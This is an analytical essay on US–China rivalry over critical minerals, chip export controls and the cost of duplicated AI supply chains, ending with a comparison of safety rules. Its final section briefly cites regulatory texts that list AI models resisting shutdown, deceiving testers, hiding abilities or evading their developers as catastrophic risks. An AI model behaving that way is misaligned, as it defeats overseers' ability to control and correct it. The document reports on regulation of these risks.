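Some reports, including AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), treat the two sets of rare-earth rules as one. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April licences never lapsed. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, makes the same point about gallium, saying that Beijing has suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its general licensing system.

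Chinese officials can therefore still hold up a shipment by not issuing a licence, without breaking the truce. Japan has no such truce with China, and China's gallium exports to Japan stopped for four months in 2026 before resuming by June (Nurmamat 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

### Why such small markets give so much leverage

Gallium output responds weakly to price because gallium is a by-product of bauxite refining, and refiners don't process more bauxite just to get more gallium. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini et al., 2024) estimates that a 10% price rise increases gallium supply by only about 4% and reduces demand by about 5%. For germanium, the figures are about 7% and 2.5%. When supply falls, prices therefore have to rise a lot before supply and demand balance again.

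Most gallium plants outside China are idle. Schnebele puts capacity outside China at about 120 tonnes a year, but Japan and Russia produced 9 tonnes in 2025. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. Chinese refiners made 900 tonnes but could make 1,600 a year, so a company considering reopening a German plant has to allow for the possibility that China could add 700 tonnes to the market without building new plants.

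American users also hold little in reserve. At the end of 2025 they had 3.4 tonnes in stock, enough for roughly nine weeks at their usage of about 19 tonnes a year.

China's strength in rare earths comes from domestic demand as well as its refineries. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese factories account for over half of world demand for the rare earths used in magnets, so a refinery elsewhere is far from most of its potential buyers. The United States was a close second to China in rare-earth production in the mid-1990s, according to USGS, but it now imports more than two thirds of the rare-earth compounds and metals it uses.

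### Prices and detours

China's December 2024 export ban did not stop gallium from reaching the United States. Imports more than doubled, from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025, although the ban lasted until that November. The average import price rose by about 30%, to $580 a kilogram, and American consumption barely changed.

Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of raw gallium in 2025. Even if they had sent all of it to the United States, the other 16 of the 25 tonnes imported must have come from recycled factory scrap, older stocks, or China by way of a third country. Import statistics don't separate these sources, so they don't prove that traders rerouted Chinese metal. But a route through third countries certainly existed. Between 2021 and 2024, Canada, Japan and Germany supplied 66% of American imports of gallium metal, and of the three only Japan was still producing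 raw gallium.

Price differences give traders a reason to use such routes. In the months after licensing began in 2023, the price of gallium rose 18% in China but 68% on the world market, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). Traders could therefore profit by buying gallium in China and selling it abroad, whether they exported it legally or not.

Germanium buyers fared worse. China's germanium exports in the first nine months of the year fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025, according to USGS (2026). More than half of the 2025 exports went to Belgium and Germany, where firms could have resold some to American customers, but they had far less to sell. The European price rose from $3,150 a kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October, about three and a half times its level two years earlier. China's controls were only part of the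 cause, since data-centre construction was also raising demand for optical fibre, which contains germanium.

An export ban on one country works rather like a tax as long as other countries can resell the goods to it. To cut off supply, Beijing would have to control what foreign companies do with Chinese minerals after buying them. Its suspended rule on foreign-made goods would do this for rare earths, so it is a much more serious threat than the gallium ban was.

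### What a complete cut-off would cost

Nassar and colleagues, who work for or with the US Geological Survey, modelled the more extreme case in which China exports no gallium or germanium to anyone for a year. Stocks and idle plants elsewhere fill part of the gap, and the rising price drives away some buyers. For gallium, the quantity available outside China ends up 39.5% lower. With a demand elasticity of −0.53, the ratio of the new price to the old one is

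P′/P = (1 − 0.395)^(1/−0.53) ≈ 2.6

The second stage of the model uses tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another. A program looks for the pattern of production closest to the old one that uses no more gallium than is available. Only some of the chip industry's products contain gallium, so the model cuts those first, then traces the effects on the companies that buy them. The total fall in the industries' value added is the loss of gross domestic product (GDP).

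That loss is $3.1 billion for gallium, $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9 billion) for both at once. The gallium loss is only 0.013% of GDP, but it is about 23 times what the United States spent on imports of gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers in 2025. Higher prices cause just 6% of the gallium loss. The rest comes from devices that factories cannot make, so a chipmaker paying more would do little for the economy as a whole if the metal isn't available.

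The germanium estimate already looks too low. In the model, a complete halt to Chinese exports raises the price by only 26%, partly because stocks held elsewhere could make up for as much as 58% of the lost exports. The actual price rose 71% in ten months while China was still exporting. The model uses data from 2021 and 2022, before the boom in AI data centres. It also leaves out foreign-made devices that American shops and factories could no longer get because the makers had run out of Chinese metal.

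USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* extends the method to 84 minerals and multiplies each loss by the probability of a cut-off. Samarium, a rare earth that China put under export licensing, ranks first, with a probability-weighted loss of nearly $4.5 billion. China had restricted eight of the ten minerals that the Department of the Interior lists as the highest-ranked.

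The ranking depends heavily on the probabilities, though. USGS (2025) set them at 100% for the 17 minerals that China had already restricted or banned. If South Africa stopped selling rhodium, which ranks second, it would cost the United States $64 billion, about fourteen times as much as losing Chinese samarium. But USGS puts the chance of losing South African rhodium at 3.9%.

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025, even though losses of a few billion dollars seem small for a $29 trillion economy. Two factors that GDP models leave out likely explain this. The losses would fall heavily on a few industries with political influence, such as car makers and defence contractors. Beijing could also restrict many minerals at once, and American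 officials had no reliable way to know how far it would go.

### The price of using a chokepoint

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how trade can become a means of coercion. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone wants to connect where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, the chokepoint effect. Their main examples come from finance and the internet. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, gave the United States information about terrorist financing, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure.

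China's refineries fit the theory fairly well. The licensing system provides the chokepoint, and officials can also use it to learn about foreign supply chains, because they examine who will use a mineral and for what. But one part of the theory fits badly, since a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas gallium from Quebec would work just as well if nobody else bought it. China's hold on minerals depends on low costs, scale and know-how, all of which other countries can reproduce by spending money.

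This creates a dilemma for whoever controls the chokepoint. Suppose a cut-off would cost the buying country L, and a plant that prevented the loss would cost K to build. If p is the probability of a cut-off during the plant's life, the plant is worth building when

pL > K

A zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, offers a rough example. Its owner, Nyrstar, was considering a $150 million project that it believed could supply up to 80% of American consumption of gallium and germanium. That would cover the whole shortfall in Nassar and colleagues' model, so L is about $3.4 billion and the plant is worth building if p is above

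150 million ÷ 3.4 billion ≈ 4.4%

This leaves out running costs, but the margin is large. An American official might reasonably have put the chance of a Chinese cut-off below 4.4% before 2023, but nobody could after December 2024. Each time Beijing uses the chokepoint, it raises p, the chance of a cut-off, which strengthens the case for building the plants that would make the chokepoint useless.

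The United States still produces no raw gallium because the costs and benefits of doing so fall on different people. A shortage would hurt chipmakers and their customers, but a refinery's owner earns only the price of the metal. All the gallium that American companies used in 2025 would have cost about $11 million at that year's import price, a small return for building a refinery that Chinese competitors could undercut. The dilemma therefore arises only if someone pays for the wider benefit. The US government has begun to do so, with a $29.9 million award for a demonstration plant in Louisiana and up to $6 million for research. For germanium, Rhodium Group proposes going further, with guaranteed purchases and minimum prices. It also suggests that the big cloud companies' need for optical fibre could support new production in the United States, Canada and Belgium.

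Suspending a ban eases Beijing's dilemma but doesn't remove it. If Beijing abolished its controls permanently, prices would probably fall and many foreign projects would lose their funding, but it would also give up the threat of using them. Renewing a suspension for two months at a time maintains that threat, which investors in Canada and Australia can also see.

### Whose leverage lasts longer

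| Input | What a substitute requires | Likely replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium | Restarted plants, or recovery equipment at existing alumina and zinc refineries | A few years |
| Heavy rare earths | New mines, separation plants and magnet factories | Into the 2030s |
| Advanced AI chips | High-bandwidth memory and extreme ultraviolet lithography | About 2028 for enough memory, about 2035 or later for lithography |

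The gallium figure is a judgement. USGS sees potential for production in Germany, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada and Greece. Gallium production is relatively easy to expand because it doesn't require a new mine, but expansion has still been slow. Output outside China was the same in 2025 as in 2024, more than a year after the first controls.

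New supplies of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium take longer to develop because they require new mines, which take eight years to open. Rhodium Group expects China to keep substantial leverage until the end of the decade even if efforts to find other suppliers go as well as possible.

On these estimates, American leverage lasts longer, mainly because of lithography, but Chinese leverage works faster. Chips already in China keep running after Washington blocks sales of new ones, while a factory that runs out of gallium has to stop. China therefore has the advantage in a six-month dispute, but the United States has it over ten years, provided it and its allies pay for the refineries in the meantime.

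The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress may attach to the annual defence budget, could also give Washington a faster way to put pressure on China. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop repairing and supplying parts for restricted chipmaking machines that Chinese factories already own. Rhodium Group expects those machines to degrade and eventually fail without repairs and parts.

### How retaliation could end in separation

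The bill is also a plausible start to a much larger break, because China could respond by restricting magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which toolmakers need. From there the two governments could reach a full separation through a series of steps, each of which would look like a reasonable answer to the last:

1. Washington and its allies stop servicing chipmaking machines in China.
2. Beijing lets its suspensions expire and refuses licences for the minerals that foreign toolmakers use.
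3. Companies in Japan, South Korea and Europe run short. Beijing offers supplies to those that ignore the American rules and applies its rule on foreign-made goods to those that follow them.
4. Each government pays for replacements at home and in friendly countries, and requires its companies to use them.
5. Once the replacements work, neither side loses much from the next cut-off, so neither has much reason to avoid it.

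The first three steps are easy to undo, because an official can restore a licence in an afternoon and factories would soon be running again. The fourth is harder to undo. Subsidised refineries would fail if their customers went back to cheaper Chinese metal after a truce, so governments would have to keep the barriers up to protect them. A trade dispute could then turn into two separate industries, although the replacement times mean that the split would take until well into the 2030s.

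China's hold on gallium will weaken as foreign refineries open, whatever Beijing does. The danger in the meantime is that this gives Beijing an incentive to use its leverage early. A leader who expects to lose leverage within five years, for example, has some reason to use it in the second year, especially if the other side's advantage will last for ten.

So far, several things have stopped the sequence early. Both countries have felt the effects of a trade war and seem to want to avoid another. Both would also lose something if the truce ended. In September 2026 they agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that Beijing is pressing Washington to make the cuts. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, since he faces a major Communist Party congress in 2027 while purges continue among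 senior officials.

Rerouting minerals through third countries weakens an export ban, which may tempt the government that imposed it to adopt harsher controls. But it also keeps foreign factories open, so the targeted government is under less pressure to retaliate.

### The test of November 2026

On 9 November, before Washington published its rule on remote access to chips, China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalised the extension of their wider truce at the same time. The extension of the pause is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing reacts to chip controls. The suspension of China's gallium controls is a better test, because it was due to expire on 27 November, eight days after the new rule took effect.

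Beijing could have retaliated unusually easily, by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports expire. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that the American rule broke the understanding between the two presidents and had warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension by two months while keeping the ban on US military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

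China responded to tighter chip controls in December 2024 with a mineral ban almost at once, but a 2026 rule that threatened nearly a third of its expected computing power led only to a warning and an extension.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted. Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of chip sales to China, as chief executive, which gave some support to Zhou's view. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early as a signal to Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University rejected the idea that the extension was a reward for Huang. He thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce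 while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

Zhou's and Zhao's explanations fit the leverage dilemma better than goodwill alone does. The American rule will do little harm until officials enforce it, and a ban in November would have used up Chinese leverage on a threat that Trump might still soften. The ban would also have helped every company trying to raise money for a gallium plant. Beijing lost almost nothing by waiting, because it could reinstate the ban in January.

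Within a day, on 25 November, Washington proposed new tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% tariff on China. Beijing objected and reserved the right to respond, but again took no action. In July it had also condemned a set of American tariffs without retaliating (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*). The November tariffs may be milder than they sound. Washington exempted the goods in the $30 billion arrangement, and people familiar with the plan told The Straits Times that the total rate would stay within the level the two countries had agreed.

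Two months of restraint is weak evidence that the truce will last. China's pause on its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027 and its pause on gallium controls ends on 27 January, while data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get American licences. Unless Washington signals early how it will handle those licences, Beijing will have to decide whether to renew both pauses before it knows how much computing power China will lose under the licensing rule.

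## What it costs to build everything twice

If Washington and Beijing each pay for a replacement whenever the other threatens a cut-off, the world will end up with two sets of chip factories, software and AI models. Some of that spending would have happened anyway. Duplication is only the part that a joined market would not need. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost of supplying a quantity Q of computing. If the two blocs need Q₁ and Q₂, duplication costs

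D = C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) − C(Q₁ + Q₂)

Most AI investment cancels out of this sum. Chinese users need data centres to answer their queries whether or not the two markets are joined, so a new data centre in China adds about as much to the last term as to the others. The remainder is mostly work that only needs doing once, such as inventing a lithography machine, plus the economies of scale that neither bloc can reach alone.

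Duplicated work from ordinary competition isn't a cost of the split either. Nvidia, AMD and Google all design AI chips, and their engineers must often solve the same problems, but they would do that in a joined market too. Huawei, a harder case, was already designing AI chips before the first American controls of 2022, so only some of its spending is a result of the split.

Spare capacity can also look like duplication. A government might subsidise a chip plant outside Taiwan because an earthquake could stop production on the island. Buyers in a joined market would have the same reason to want that plant, so it counts as insurance. A plant built only to survive an embargo belongs in D.

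### Four sources of extra cost

The first is fixed cost. Chip companies spend 22% of sales on research and 26% on plant and equipment, a combination no other industry matches, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby. Research alone came to about $90 billion in 2019, on sales of $412 billion. ASML spent $8 billion bringing extreme ultraviolet lithography into production, after decades of research by laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. China would have to repeat much of that work even if it needed only a few dozen machines.

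The cost of training a leading AI model is also fixed, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Matsuoka expects one such training run to cost between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, up from about $1.5 billion in 2026. By then, a follower could match the previous generation for as little as $5 million by building on open models and distilling stronger ones. A complete split would remove that option, so the second bloc would have to pay the full price or fall further behind.

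The second source of extra cost is lost learning. A foundry's engineers gradually find out what ruins chips and fix it, so costs fall with experience. If two industries divide the world's orders and keep their findings to themselves, each has less experience to learn from.

Third, Chinese chips use more electricity. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system built from its 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. China could have enough electricity in 2030 to run 280 gigawatts of data centres, but with Huawei's hardware they would do only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware.

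This sounds enormously wasteful, but electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. On Matsuoka's assumptions, Nvidia's GB300 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, cooling and other overheads add 30%, and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour:

1.4 × 1.3 × $0.08 ≈ $0.15 an hour

The chip costs about $2.76 an hour in total, with its purchase price spread over four years. Using 2.5 times as much power would add only about 8% to that. Power use matters much more where the grid has no spare capacity, because operators there can't simply buy more electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the inefficiency of Huawei's chips will probably hurt its exports more than its domestic sales.

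The last source of cost is software. One researcher estimates that moving an established project to Huawei's chips adds at least 50% to its time and cost. That estimate doesn't include testing later changes on both platforms. The total cost depends on the number of programs and hardly at all on how many people use each one, so it is trivial for a popular chatbot but a burden for a bank with hundreds of small internal tools. AI agents that rewrite code are already reducing this cost.

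### An illustration of lost learning

The following numbers are invented, except that the smaller bloc's share matches China's share of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, and one market splits 85 to 15. A bloc with a share s of the output then has a unit cost, relative to the joined market, of

s^(−0.32)

The exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8.

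| | Share of output | Unit cost (joined market = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Large bloc | 85% | 1.05 |
| Small bloc | 15% | 1.84 |
| Both together | 100% | 1.17 |

The large bloc pays 5% more, the small one 84% more, and the two together 17% more. With an even split, each would pay 25% more. So if China built up its industry until it was as large as the American one, its cost increase would fall from 84% to 25%, but the world's would rise from 17% to 25%.

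The example assumes that both blocs start from nothing, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had already learned from foreign machines and published research. It holds total output fixed, although subsidies might increase it. It also assumes that everyone in a joined market learns together, but TSMC doesn't tell Samsung how it improves its yields. This last problem matters less for AI chips than for most products, because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. The example also leaves out the other three sources of cost, so 17% is not a forecast, and the actual figure could be higher.

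### What the two sides are spending

Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026) report in *The Great Divide*, a BCG article, that capital spending by the largest American technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, against $63 billion in China. They expected the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $740 billion that year, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). For data centres alone, Rhodium Group finds that the ratio of American to Chinese spending widened from five to one in 2022 and 2023 to ten to one in 2025. The $295 billion national grid of data centres that Beijing outlined in a June 2026 draft plan could narrow the gap.

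On these totals, Chinese technology companies accounted for about 14% of the two countries' combined spending in 2025. That is a rough upper limit on the share wasted by duplicating data centres, and the actual share was far lower.

In the chip industry, governments pay directly. China's third national chip fund, Big Fund III, has $47.5 billion. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants and added a 25% tax credit for chip plants, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). The report also projected around $2.3 trillion of private investment in the industry.

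Some Chinese money has clearly been wasted. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, because builders could supply the halls, power and water but not enough advanced servers. The figure comes from a March 2025 press report and is hard to reconcile with Chinese labs' constant complaints that they lack compute, unless most of the idle halls have the wrong chips or none.

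On the American side, the most visible loss is Nvidia's. When Washington halted H20 sales to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use, and told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue the next quarter. The think tank ITIF (2025) warns that losing Chinese customers would leave American chipmakers with less money for research, which would make their future chips worse. AI companies have made the same argument in Washington.

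The argument is sound for a company with spare capacity, but Nvidia hasn't had much. Its total revenue rose in that quarter anyway, because other customers bought more. While memory and packaging are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to a buyer elsewhere, so the lost sale barely affects its research budget. ITIF's warning would be more convincing if the AI boom ended, and it applies more strongly to makers of chipmaking tools, for which China is a very large market.

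### The 2021 estimate for self-sufficient chips

The best-known estimate of the cost of duplication predates the AI boom. Varas and colleagues considered a hypothetical in which every region made all the chips it used in 2019. Building those parallel supply chains would have cost $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion up front and another $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and chips would have cost 35% to 65% more. The top of the annual range nearly equals the whole industry's 2019 profit of $126 billion, a comparison Tom's Hardware quotes from the study.

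That is a much more extreme case than a US–China split. An American bloc could still use Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese factories, so two blocs would duplicate far less than half a dozen self-sufficient regions. The lobby behind the study was also asking Congress for about $50 billion in incentives, so it had an interest in contrasting that sum with the more than $1 trillion it argued complete American self-sufficiency would cost over ten years.

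Some of the extra cost companies report is also a subsidy they would have received elsewhere. Over ten years, a chip plant in the United States costs 25% to 50% more than one in Asia, but Varas and colleagues attribute 40% to 70% of the difference to government incentives. A subsidy shifts cost to taxpayers without saving any labour, steel or electricity, so the loss to the world as a whole is smaller than the extra cost in a chipmaker's accounts.

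The study is more useful for assessing duplication as a form of insurance. If Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, electronics makers would lose about $490 billion in revenue. Regional self-sufficiency would be worth its annual cost only if the chance of such a stoppage were between 9% and 26% a year, even ignoring the trillion dollars needed up front. The $50 billion programme, which would produce 19 advanced plants in ten years according to the study, costs about $5 billion a year. If those plants saved a third of the lost revenue, which is an untested assumption, the programme would break even at a yearly chance of about 3%. Lost revenue overstates the economic damage in both cases, but a little spare capacity is still much cheaper insurance than a complete second supply chain.

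### What decoupling does to national income

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), estimates the wider losses at around 5% of GDP for many economies. According to The Star's *IMF's Berger warns China tech decoupling would slash global GDP* (2021), that is about ten times the estimated cost of the tariffs the two countries had imposed by then.

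Cerdeiro and colleagues built the estimate from three effects:

1. **Less trade.** Exporters lose customers, invest less and hire fewer people, while importers pay more for substitutes.
2. **Misallocation.** Workers and capital move into industries that the country is worse at. A model of 165 countries raises trade barriers between the blocs until at least 95% of high-tech trade disappears. For electronics this means making the barriers four times as high.
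3. **Lost knowledge.** Using patent citations and research spending, the authors estimate that foreign research added 0.4% to 0.5% a year to productivity in the leading economies between 2000 and 2013. They then stop that flow between blocs for eight years and let it recover over three.

They ran six scenarios, which differ in who splits from whom and whether other countries have to take sides. Taking sides turns out to matter a great deal. These are the long-run losses from misallocation alone, as a percentage of output:

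| | China | United States | Germany | South Korea | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US and China split | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Everyone joins the bloc they trade with most | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 |

Germany and South Korea do worse than either the United States or China in the second case, because their industries sell to both. Mexico gains because it trades mainly with the United States and no longer has to compete with China there.

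The 5% figure often cited in arguments about AI doesn't measure the effect of an AI split. It comes from a model in which trade stops in electronics, machinery and transport equipment, including Chinese cars and washing machines as well as chips. Trade in services, including cloud computing and AI models, continues. The model has no industrial policy, so governments don't pay for replacements. It also leaves out diverging technical standards, which Cerdeiro and colleagues say could make the losses hard to reverse.

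Later estimates vary widely, mostly because they describe different kinds of split. The Standard's *IMF warns of fragmentation risk* covers an IMF staff report from January 2023. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) examines reduced trade between China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The consultancy NERA published an update in 2026. *Playing with Blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measures what has already happened.

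| Source | The break | Effect on output or income |
|---|---|---|
| The Standard, on the IMF in 2023 | Severe fragmentation of the world economy | Up to −7% worldwide, and −8% to −12% in some countries if technology decouples too |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2024 | Integration returns to its level in 2000 | −4.5% worldwide if production moves home, up to −1.8% if it moves to friendly countries |
| NERA, 2026 | Complete separation of East and West | Up to −$6.9 trillion |
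| Bonadio and colleagues, 2025 | Actual changes in trade costs, 2015 to 2023 | +0.4% to +0.6% in the median country |

The last row is surprising because 51 of the 66 countries in Bonadio and colleagues' model gained from the rearrangement of trade, even though American imports from China fell by about 40% relative to GDP over those eight years. Barriers rose between the blocs but fell inside them, and trade became very slightly cheaper on average.

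This doesn't refute the earlier warnings, because Bonadio and colleagues leave out knowledge transfer and economies of scale, two of the main reasons to expect duplication to be expensive. In the 2021 study, lost knowledge is a larger cost to the United States than either of the other effects. The period Bonadio and colleagues study also ends in 2023, when hardly any layer of AI had split. Their study does show that a country can move a lot of trade away from a rival without becoming poorer if someone else can make the goods. So far, almost no one else can make advanced chips or refined rare earths.

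### Does a second stack slow AI down?

If computing becomes about 25% cheaper each year, as Matsuoka expects, the illustration's 5% cost increase would set the large bloc back by roughly two months, and its 84% increase would set the small bloc back by roughly two years. The most capable models come from the large bloc, so lost learning would barely delay them. It would delay China much more, which is the purpose of the export controls.

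Lost ideas could matter more in frontier research. In the decade to 2020, 60% of semiconductor papers from American institutions had foreign co-authors, most often from China. Lang and colleagues report that China now produces about a third of the AI publications in the world's most-cited 10%, more than the United States. The IMF's productivity data stop in 2013, when Chinese research was much weaker, so they probably understate what American labs would lose if Chinese labs stopped publishing, though nobody has a good estimate of that loss.

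Others expect rivalry to speed up AI because frightened governments spend money that investors otherwise would not, but there is little evidence of this in total spending. Big Fund III and the CHIPS Act grants come to $86.5 billion over several years, about a tenth of what American technology companies expected to invest in 2026 alone. Customer demand is a simpler explanation for those companies' investment. Lang and colleagues report that the three largest American cloud providers hold more than $1.4 trillion in contracted future revenue and that Google's monthly volume of AI inference grew about fiftyfold in a year. Fear of China may help the companies get permits and political support, but they would be building without it.

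State money is easier to justify further down the stack, where it creates suppliers that might not otherwise exist. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, overtook Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA in the Chinese market at the end of 2025. Chinese memory production may already benefit foreign buyers too. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, as the Korean and American makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory for AI. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies has grown from 10% of the world's capacity for ordinary memory in 2024 to more than 16%, according to Rhodium Group. Prices would presumably have risen further without its supply.

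The effect of the extra spending depends on what it buys. If two blocs bid for the same Korean memory chips, they mostly raise the price, whereas building a new memory factory increases the supply. Chinese spending on chipmaking therefore probably adds to the world's computing power in the long run, though at a high cost. A subsidy for buying scarce chips adds nothing until somebody makes more of them.

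The pace of AI also depends on how quickly people outside the two leading countries get to use it. *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), estimates that AI will raise world GDP by between 1.3% and nearly 4% over ten years. In the optimistic case, the United States gains 5.4% and low-income countries gain 2.7%. If export restrictions limit access to AI, the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The paper assumes that restrictions would halve the productivity gains of poorer countries except China, so this result shows what a shortage would do, not how likely one is. Both estimates also rest on research from before AI agents could carry out long tasks, and are probably too low.

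### Who benefits from a second supplier

A Chinese stack could also do the most good in those poorer countries. In May 2026 China's best model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. The American model was better, but a company may not need the better model to sort invoices. Open-weight models also limit what suppliers can charge for closed models for routine work, and foreign customers can keep running open-weight models if a government orders the supplier to cut them off.

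That price is low partly because Chinese labs rely on American spending when they distil American models and rent or buy American chips. Engineering also lowers the price. Lang and colleagues credit more efficient model designs, which Chinese labs have a strong reason to look for because they are short of chips. The labs publish much of what they find, so American companies can use it too.

These benefits depend on customers being able to switch. A second supplier keeps prices down only for someone who could buy from it, and it helps in an emergency only if its products work in the buyer's systems. Brazil has a choice if both stacks sell there, but if the border between the stacks is closed, each side bears the full cost of duplication and still has a single supplier. The case for a second stack therefore rests on competition, and it weakens as the split becomes more complete.

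*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that fragmentation slows the spread of AI overall, but that "connector" economies, which keep links with several partners, can capture diverted trade and potentially do better than they would without fragmentation. They can do this only if both the US and China allow it. Singapore is an obvious candidate, but Washington has reportedly told it to choose a side.

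## Whether safety standards diverge

A country that buys AI from both the US and China, as Singapore would like to, has to decide whose safety tests to trust, and a split could make that harder. ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* describes a study from South China Normal University that predicts American, Chinese and European AI will end up with different safety certification, because each region has committed to an approach that would be expensive to change.

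That study has little evidence about safety. It compares the abilities of models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, which are all long out of date. Its argument about commitment also fits chip factories better than safety rules, because factories take three to five years to build, while officials can rewrite rules in one year.

"Safety standards" can also mean four things. A technical standard is a document that explains how to build or test a system, and companies can usually ignore it unless a law refers to it. Binding law is the set of rules that a government can punish companies for breaking. Company practice is what developers do, such as which tests they run, what they publish and which releases they delay. Model behaviour is how a finished model responds to requests, such as one for help with a nerve agent.

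Two countries can agree on one kind of safety standard and differ on another, and a single model can look strict or lax depending on the question. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This censorship shows that Chinese content rules work at home, but it is not evidence of whether the model would help to write malware.

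### The rules in each country

Congress had passed no general safety law for the most advanced models by early December 2026, so the binding American rules come mainly from states. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. CAISI tests models, publishes some of the results and, under an agreement with the government's purchasing agency, supports evaluation of the AI that federal departments buy, according to NIST. None of the three state laws requires developers to get approval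 before releasing a model, and CAISI doesn't license models.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before releasing generative AI services that could influence public opinion in mainland China. The review focuses on political content, discrimination and privacy. Mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated material followed in September 2025. But the filing duty applies to services for the Chinese public, so it hardly affects model weights that a lab publishes for foreigners to download.

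A separate document without the force of law covers the more dangerous risks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, a national standards committee, released the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, prepared under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of models that refuse to shut down, deceive their testers or hide their abilities, and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. It also calls innovation the first priority.

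California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists the kinds of model behaviour that count, and they overlap a good deal with the Chinese list:

| Risk | California's SB 53 | China |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model that evades its developer or user | Framework 3.0: models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or seize resources |
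| Biological weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing them | The AI regulator warned of AI's biological risks in 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Framework 3.0: easier attacks by people, and attacks that agents start themselves |
| Political content | None | Central to the filing review |
| Foreign chip controls | None | Framework 3.0: a supply-chain risk |

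The United States and China identify much the same catastrophic risks but differ in what they enforce. American state law binds the largest developers on loss of control, biological risks and hacking, while the Chinese text on these risks is mostly advisory. Only China has binding rules on political content.

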